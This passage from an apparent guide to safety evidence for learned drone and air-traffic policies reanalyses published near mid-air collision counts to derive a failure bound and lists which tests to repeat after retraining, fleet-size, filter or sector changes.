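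| Changes since testing | every change to policy, filter, fleet or traffic | not applicable, as there is no fielded system |

Unlike many papers, this one tests on layouts that the policy never trained on, gives distances for its safety events, and breaks the results down by how crowded the sector was.

The published figures also allow a rough failure bound. The averages and standard deviations fit a count that adds two for each near mid-air collision, one per aircraft, over 3,000 episodes per layout, or 1,000 for each of the three trained policies. On that reading, the recommended network had 13 near mid-air collisions in 12,000 episodes:

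| Layout | Near mid-air collisions in 3,000 episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Training layout, two crossing routes | 7 |
| Three routes that merge | 1 |
| The same merge, followed by a crossing | 0 |
| Random routes | 5 |

Including the training layout in the average of 0.002 makes the result look slightly worse. On the three new layouts alone, there were six events in 9,000 episodes, with a 95% upper bound of about one in 760 episodes. This bound describes the average of three policies, so one of them could still be bad. Converting the bound into an hourly rate would require knowing how long the episodes lasted.

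Results from the random routes need extra caution. Some combinations were impossible to fly safely with speed changes alone, so the simulation could remove an aircraft that had already lost separation, if the aircraft was able to brake to a stop. This is a reasonable way to keep impossible cases out of a comparison of networks, but to support a safety claim, an evaluator would need to count the removed aircraft and check what would have happened to them.

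The choice of network also depends on the claim. By the same calculation, the two-layer network had three near mid-air collisions in 12,000 episodes, compared with 13 for the recommended one-layer network. But aircraft using the two-layer network spent 70% more time in loss of separation, a wider measure of being too close to each other. Aziz and Wei weighed both measures and preferred the one-layer network. A company whose claim counts near mid-air collisions might prefer the two-layer network, after training each one more than three times.

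### What to repeat after a change

The last line of the sheet matters most once a system is in service, because evidence about one configuration can expire when the company changes it. For the invented fleet:

| Change | What to repeat | What remains useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained policy | failure bound, failure search, disturbances, unfamiliar agents and the staged trial | claim, fault records, scenario generator and most simulator checks |
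| Different fleet size | simulated failure rate, faults that hit every drone, supervisor workload and stages 3 and 4 | tests of a single drone's hardware |
| New filter version | failure bound, failure search and close encounters, with the policy and filter together | tests of the policy without a filter |
| New operator in the sector | tests with unfamiliar agents and the overall near-miss rate | tests of motors, sensors and radios |
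| New sector | frequency of each condition, simulator checks for local wind and buildings, and stage 4 | tests of the drones' hardware |

A retrained policy needs a new failure bound and a replay of every repaired failure, even if the company changes only the random seed. The old policy's service record can still support a Bayesian prior for the new one. Each drone can check a digital fingerprint of its weights before take-off to confirm that it is running the tested policy.

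A change in fleet size can affect safety even when the software stays the same. Suppose the company adds two drones to its ten. The number of pairs of drones rises 47%, from 45 to 66. If the risk per pair stays constant, the simulated upper bound rises from 0.78 to 1.14 near misses per 1,000 hours, and the fleet no longer meets its claim. A smaller fleet will usually be safer, but the company should still test it, since the policy may have learned to rely on busier traffic.

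Updating the drones in stages can create a fleet that nobody has tested. If the company installs the new policy on five drones on Monday and the other five on Tuesday, the two versions fly together for a day, and they may have learned to swerve in opposite directions. The company should either update all ten while they are on the ground or test the old and new policies together first.
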